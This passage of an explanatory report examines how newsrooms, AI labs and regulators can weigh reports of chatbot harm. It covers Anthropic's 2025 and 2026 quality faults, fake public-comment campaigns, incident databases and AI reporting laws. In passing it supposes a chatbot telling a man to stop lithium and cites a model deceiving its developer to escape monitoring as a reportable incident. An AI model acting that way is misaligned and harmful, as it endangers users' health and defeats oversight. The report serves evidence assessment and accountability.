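| An instruction told Claude Code to write less | 16–20 April 2026 | Poorer code |

The complaints in 2025 were hard to interpret because the faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different services. Anthropic called the result a "confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request went to the wrong server, later ones in the conversation usually went there too, so one person might get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.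 About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message, and the rest could truthfully have reported online that Claude was working fine.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change the company had made that day in how it spread traffic across its servers.

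Anthropic took from a few days to several weeks to confirm the faults. By 30 August, it had acknowledged a 56.5-hour fault in its Opus models. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the routing fault on 9 September, 35 days after it began and 11 days after the jump in complaints. The full explanation followed on 17 September.

Anthropic then promised more sensitive tests, but the next episode lasted longer. The company began looking into reports in early March 2026 and at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems. It published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

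Many people who notice a real fault are wrong about its cause. Anthropic said it never lowers quality to cope with demand, and the three faults of 2025 were accidents. In 2026, users who suspected the company had chosen to give them less were partly right. Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default effort to make the tool faster, although its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It announced the change inside the product and later called it a mistake.

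These episodes are a reason to be cautious when a company says it investigated a complaint and found nothing. Twice, Anthropic's tests passed when its users' complaints were right. The belief that most such complaints are unfounded also rests partly on companies' own investigations. A company's statement that it has changed nothing is more informative, if true, because it rules out the company's own changes as the cause.

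Complaints about delusions are harder to settle. An engineer can run the same request on a repaired server and compare the answers, but nobody can repeat a marriage without the chatbot to see how it would have gone. In both cases, though, the most useful complaint includes the conversation. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults. Submitting a conversation as feedback also lets staff read it when privacy rules might otherwise prevent them.

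The table compares what each source can show about a reported harm.

| Source | Does it happen? | How often? | Did the chatbot cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company usage estimates | Partly; outsiders can't read the conversations | Best available count of people showing signs in a week, but with unknown error rates | No, unless the company compares periods before and after a change |
| Hospital records | Yes for the illness; the chatbot's part usually rests on the patient's word | A minimum, and only among patients | Rarely; dates can show which came first |
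| Published case reports | Yes, especially if the clinician read the log | No | Sometimes, for one patient, after weighing other causes |
| Donated chat logs | Yes for what the chatbot wrote | No; donors chose to take part | Suggestive at most |
| Company records of faults and changes | Yes for technical faults | Yes, as a share of requests or users | Often, if undoing the change ends the problem |

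## Deciding what the evidence justifies

An editor, lab employee or regulator usually has to respond to a report before most of this evidence exists. Waiting for hospital records could leave someone in danger if the report is true, but a public accusation based on a hoax could do damage that a correction won't undo.

How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let $p$ be the probability that a report is true, $B$ the cost of ignoring it if it is true, and $C$ the cost of acting on it if it is false. Acting is the better choice when $pB$ is larger than $(1-p)C$, or

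$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The table gives both costs in hours of work and assumes that ignoring a true report is as bad as losing 100 hours.

| Action | Cost if the report is false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Message the poster | 0.5 hours | 0.5% |
| Spend a day looking for similar cases | 8 hours | 7% |
| Publish a warning about the product | 100 hours | 50% |
| Name the product as the cause of an injury | 900 hours | 90% |

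These numbers are made up, and nobody can really measure the harm of a missed psychosis in hours. But the thresholds are so far apart that large errors in the estimates wouldn't change their order. If the post describes a child in danger and ignoring it would be ten times as bad, the threshold for a day's search falls below 1% and the threshold for a warning falls to about 9%.

The table also assumes that each action would prevent the harm, which a message to the poster can't do alone. A message is still worth sending even if the poster is probably lying, because the reply may include a chat log or an evasive answer, and either would change the odds a lot.

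Stating how common a harm is or what caused it requires the usage logs and health records described above, however many posts there are.

### One story at three desks

Suppose a new Reddit account posts that the writer's brother, who has bipolar disorder, stopped taking his lithium after a chatbot told him it was dulling his gifts. The post reads as if a chatbot helped write it. Over the next few weeks, five more posts describe something similar.

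| Evidence so far | Newsroom | Lab | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unverified post | Ask the writer for the conversation | Try similar prompts on the model | Search existing complaints |
| Six posts, two with nearly the same wording | Give a reporter a few days | Search stored conversations for the same advice | Ask the company what it has found |
| Two verified cases with chat logs | Publish the two cases | Fix the fault and tell users | Warn the public and request records |
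| Usage logs or health records | Report a rate and how researchers measured it | Publish the rate with its error rates | Consider new rules or enforcement |

After the first post, the newsroom can ask questions but doesn't have enough evidence to publish. After the sixth, a reporter should investigate, remembering that one person may have written the two similar posts. Once the reporter has verified two cases, the newsroom can write that the chatbot told two people to stop taking a prescribed drug. It can't write that this is common. It also can't write that the chatbot caused a relapse, because people with bipolar disorder sometimes stop taking lithium without encouragement.

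The lab can test the claim without knowing whether the brother exists. An employee can bring up lithium with the model in several ways, including late in a long conversation while posing as a user who thinks he has a mission. If the model advises him to stop taking it, the lab has a fault to fix, even if the story was invented. If the model gives good advice, that proves less, because the brother may have used an older version or a persona he had set up months before.

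The lab can then search its stored conversations, which no outsider can do. Suppose its software flags 400 conversations in a month in which the model seems to advise stopping a prescribed drug. Staff read 100 of them at random and agree with 60, so about 240 are probably real. If two million conversations that month were about prescribed drugs, the model gave the advice in at least 12 of every 100,000. If the lab runs the same search on the month before its last update and finds only 20 cases among a similar number of conversations, the update is the likely cause of the bad advice. But the lab can't see whether anyone followed it.

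With the brother's permission, staff could also look up his conversation and any records the company keeps of the model version and custom instructions in use at the time. This would settle most of the questions a reporter spends weeks on.

None of this happens unless the report reaches someone who can run the search. In March 2025, the emails from confused users went to OpenAI's chief executive while its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence. A lab could assign one person to log outside reports, including Reddit posts, and record what the company checked. Users who post about a conversation can help by also submitting it through the product's feedback button, since privacy rules may otherwise keep staff from reading it.

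The regulator can't search the logs, but after six posts it can ask the company how many such conversations it found and how it searched for them. It may also be able to warn people earlier than the table suggests. "Talk to your doctor before you stop taking a prescribed drug, whatever a chatbot tells you" is good advice even if all six posts are fake, so issuing it in response to a hoax would do almost no harm.

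### What each mistake costs

A newsroom that publishes a hoax has to retract it, and the company it accused may lose customers for no reason. The hoax also makes people less likely to believe real victims who come forward later. If the newsroom ignores a true report, the fault may continue and hurt more people.

Casey Newton learned within days that his food-delivery whistleblower was a fraud, but a reporter who deletes a true message will probably never find out it was true. A newsroom that learns only from the mistakes it discovers will therefore become more and more sceptical. It could correct for this by keeping the messages it dismisses and checking a random sample. If 3 of 20 are genuine and the newsroom dismissed 400 that year, it probably dismissed around 60 genuine messages.

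Publicly calling a post fake can also hurt someone. The Zurich researchers had planted false stories, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) quotes a message from one of them saying that they were receiving "dozens of death threats". Strangers might also threaten a woman if a newspaper wrongly said she had invented her husband's breakdown. A public accusation of fakery therefore requires about as much evidence as publishing the story would, while quietly setting a post aside requires little.

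Companies can also easily dismiss true complaints by pointing to bots. OpenAI has found fake accounts complaining about ChatGPT, so a spokesperson could truthfully tell reporters that hostile operations post false complaints about its products. Some readers would then discount a mother's complaint that has nothing to do with those accounts. Writers on disinformation call the company's benefit from this doubt the "liar's dividend".

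OpenAI was more careful than that when it exposed the Chinese operation, because it described particular accounts and explained why it linked them. If a company says only that "many" complaints come from bots, reporters should ask which accounts it means, what the evidence is, and whether the complaint they are writing about is one of them. A company that holds the chat log can also offer to check it, with the user's consent, instead of arguing about who is a bot.

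### Thousands of letters about gas heaters

American regulators have dealt with mass fake testimony for years because agencies must invite public comments on most new rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

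The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign to repeal net neutrality. According to Common Dreams (2021), it hired firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses. They produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 49 cents each. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. This happened five years before ChatGPT was released. The investigation also left more than four million comments that it did not identify as fake, and anyone who threw out the whole file would have ignored those people too.

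A more recent case shows how quickly people can start treating a suspicion as fact. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

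Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff at the regulator contacted 172 of the people named on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. With so few replies, the true share of people who knew nothing about the emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. The regulator said it could draw no firm conclusion. If half of the 172 had replied, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points, so phoning each person might have settled the matter.

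Other details also raised suspicion. One email thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, but the constituents named as the senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

This evidence is about whether the people named had agreed to send the emails. It doesn't show that AI wrote them. The Los Angeles Times said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive later denied that it had used any. The newspaper's headline referred to comments from an "AI-powered platform", but the headline on the reprint called them "AI-generated". So did Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). By June 2026 the sponsor of a state bill was writing that AI had generated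 at least 20,000 comments, in a statement that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) reproduces. The original article included the caveat, but people who retell a story often work from its headline, so the headline needs it too.

It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But a US attorney had threatened to sue if the board went ahead, and about 250 people joined the meeting, where many opponents were worried about cost. Evidence that some of the emails were fake therefore wouldn't show that the opposition as a whole was fake.

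A software firm that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a similar rule to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid the firm. The oil company Chevron gave the group about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rule. The group didn't answer questions about what the money was for, so the payment is a good reason to keep asking but doesn't show that Chevron paid for the letters.

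### Rules against faking

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* in 2021, before chatbots were common. It advises agencies to group identical comments but still report the total, to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and to let people disown comments that someone else submitted in their name, even after the deadline. It also advises agencies to disclose when they rely on a comment they know is computer-generated or falsely attributed.

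Most of this would work for complaints about chatbots. ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes from software, so if a woman had a chatbot draft a complaint from her own notes, it wouldn't count. An agency that used a detector to apply the definition would probably flag her complaint anyway.

ACUS took no position on how much the number of comments should matter. Randolph May, a senior fellow at ACUS, warned in a separate statement against treating comments as a vote. An agency can judge an argument about the price of heat pumps on its merits, whoever wrote it. But a story about a brother and his lithium is much weaker evidence if the brother doesn't exist, and ACUS makes a similar point about commenters who claim to know a situation personally.

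California has now made some of this faking illegal. Under a law the governor signed on 30 September, nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person submitted information to a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own submissions, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. The Assembly committee had proposed both provisions. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it would make taking part harder and do little about fraud.

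The ban applies only to faking done with AI. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that his company didn't use AI for the heater campaign, the ban wouldn't have covered the case its sponsor cited to justify it, though other laws might.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* bans buying and selling fake reviews. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, it took effect in October 2024, applies to reviews written by people or by AI, and carries penalties of up to $51,744 per violation. An AI company that bought 100 fake reviews of a rival's chatbot could owe more than $5 million, compared with the $26 it costs to verify 100 US accounts. The rule is aimed at businesses, so it is unlikely to deter someone who invents a story for fun, and a horror story on Reddit may not count as a review.

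### Complaint files and incident databases

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database received 6.5 million consumer reports in 2024. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) describes them as unverified and says they don't come from a survey. A complaint to the FTC establishes only that somebody filed one, though the phrase makes a story sound official. Complaints can even name the wrong company. FedScoop found that some complaints about Elon Musk's xAI were really about unrelated cryptocurrency services. An FTC spokesperson wouldn't say whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any AI company.

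FedScoop's article is a good model for newsrooms that use such files. It warns readers near the top that the claims are unverified, and later adds that the companies may not have caused the problems and that the allegations may be unfounded. A reporter who has checked part of a story helps readers more by saying which part ("She showed us the conversation on his phone, but we haven't spoken to his doctor") than by writing "we could not independently verify her account".

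Incident databases add another layer between the witness and the reader. The AI Incident Database lists six reports on the Zurich experiment, including The Atlantic's article, under a single incident. A report there is usually a news article, so anyone who counts reports instead of incidents would count the experiment six times. Incidents also vary widely in size, and while this one covers more than a thousand comments, another may cover one person.

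The OECD's monitor relies more on software. *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* is its entry on the peptide marketing that led r/Biohackers to ban some posts. As in the entry on the Reddit psychosis thread, AI wrote both the summary and the reason for listing the case. The reason given is that the article mentions AI agents flooding Reddit with promotional posts, and that this harmed the community. The software judged what an article said, and the entry describes no separate check on the companies or the posts.

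Suppose the sister in the lithium example posts on Reddit, complains to the FTC and talks to a newspaper, and both databases then list the article. Those five records all describe one man. A careful analyst would trace each record back to a person and a date before counting them.

### What companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). The law firm O'Melveny puts the deadline at 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The public can also report incidents through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

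Most stories of chatbot harm probably don't qualify as critical safety incidents. O'Melveny's list of these includes the theft of a model that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A chatbot that tells one man to stop taking lithium doesn't clearly fit any of these. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law requires the portal to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but not a chat log.

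From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor an anonymised report on these incidents each year. CalMatters (2025) found that the law's transparency measures do not provide full public visibility, so the public may still learn little about individual cases.

The European Union's rules are broader but mostly not in force yet. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). But in July the EU postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Until then, Article 73 will probably apply to few systems, if any. Even after that, a chatbot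 that people use for company may not count as high-risk.

Chatbot companies also have duties that cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to HaystackID, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the July changes didn't delay them. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) places incidents with such models under a separate article of the Act, Article 55. The Commission's AI Office will also receive serious-incident reports from providers that it alone supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include companies whose products run on their own models, as ChatGPT does. In August 2026, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems as a draft.

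These EU duties fall on companies, so a relative's report may go no further unless someone at the company receives it and takes it seriously. For now, a person in either place who wants an official record of a chatbot's role in a breakdown would probably do better to report it to a consumer-protection agency as well as the company.

### A checklist and an intake form

The checklist is for anyone deciding what to do with a report or a group of reports.

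1. Is anyone in danger now? If so, deal with that before checking anything.
2. What exactly would you be claiming: that this can happen, that someone should look into it, that it is common, or that the chatbot caused it?
3. What would it cost to act if the report is false, and to do nothing if it is true?
4. Have you asked the writer for the conversation, and for their own words if a chatbot drafted the report?
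5. Are you treating polished prose or a new account as proof of a hoax?
6. How many separate people are behind the reports, once you remove reposts, retellings and database copies?
7. Did the reports start before or after the news coverage?
8. Can someone test the chatbot directly, without knowing whether the witness is real?
9. If a company says the complaints are fake, which accounts does it mean, and has it offered to check the log?
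10. Do the headline and summary say what you haven't verified?
11. Have you kept a record of the reports you dismissed?

A good reporting form makes most of these questions easier to answer. It should show a crisis number before the first question and store contact details separately under a case number. An investigator could then ask the organisation to contact a witness without learning the witness's name. This was impossible with the 185 reports that the Human Line Project passed to researchers. The form should ask for the story before it asks about causes or symptoms, because people tend to remember what a question suggests.

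| What to ask | How it helps later |
|---|---|
| What happened first, and what happened next? | Gives the person's own account before anyone suggests an explanation |
| Did this happen to you or to someone else? What did you see yourself? | Separates what a relative saw from what they heard |
| When did it start, and is there a message or appointment that fixes the date? | Shows whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first |
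| Which chatbot and model was it? Were there custom instructions, a persona or saved memories? | Lets a lab try to reproduce the behaviour |
| Do you still have the conversation? Please don't delete or edit it. | Preserves the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote |
| Did a chatbot or another person help you write this? You can attach your notes. | Shows which details are yours, with no penalty for using help |
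| Had you read or heard about similar cases before this happened? | Helps to separate independent reports from ones that news coverage shaped |
| Where else have you reported or posted this? | Stops one case from becoming several |
| Who else saw it, and are there medical, police or work records? | Gives an investigator somewhere to check |
| Were there earlier episodes of illness? (optional) | Helps a clinician to judge the chatbot's part |
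| May we contact you, show this to the company, or publish it? | Records each permission separately, so the person can withdraw one and keep the others |
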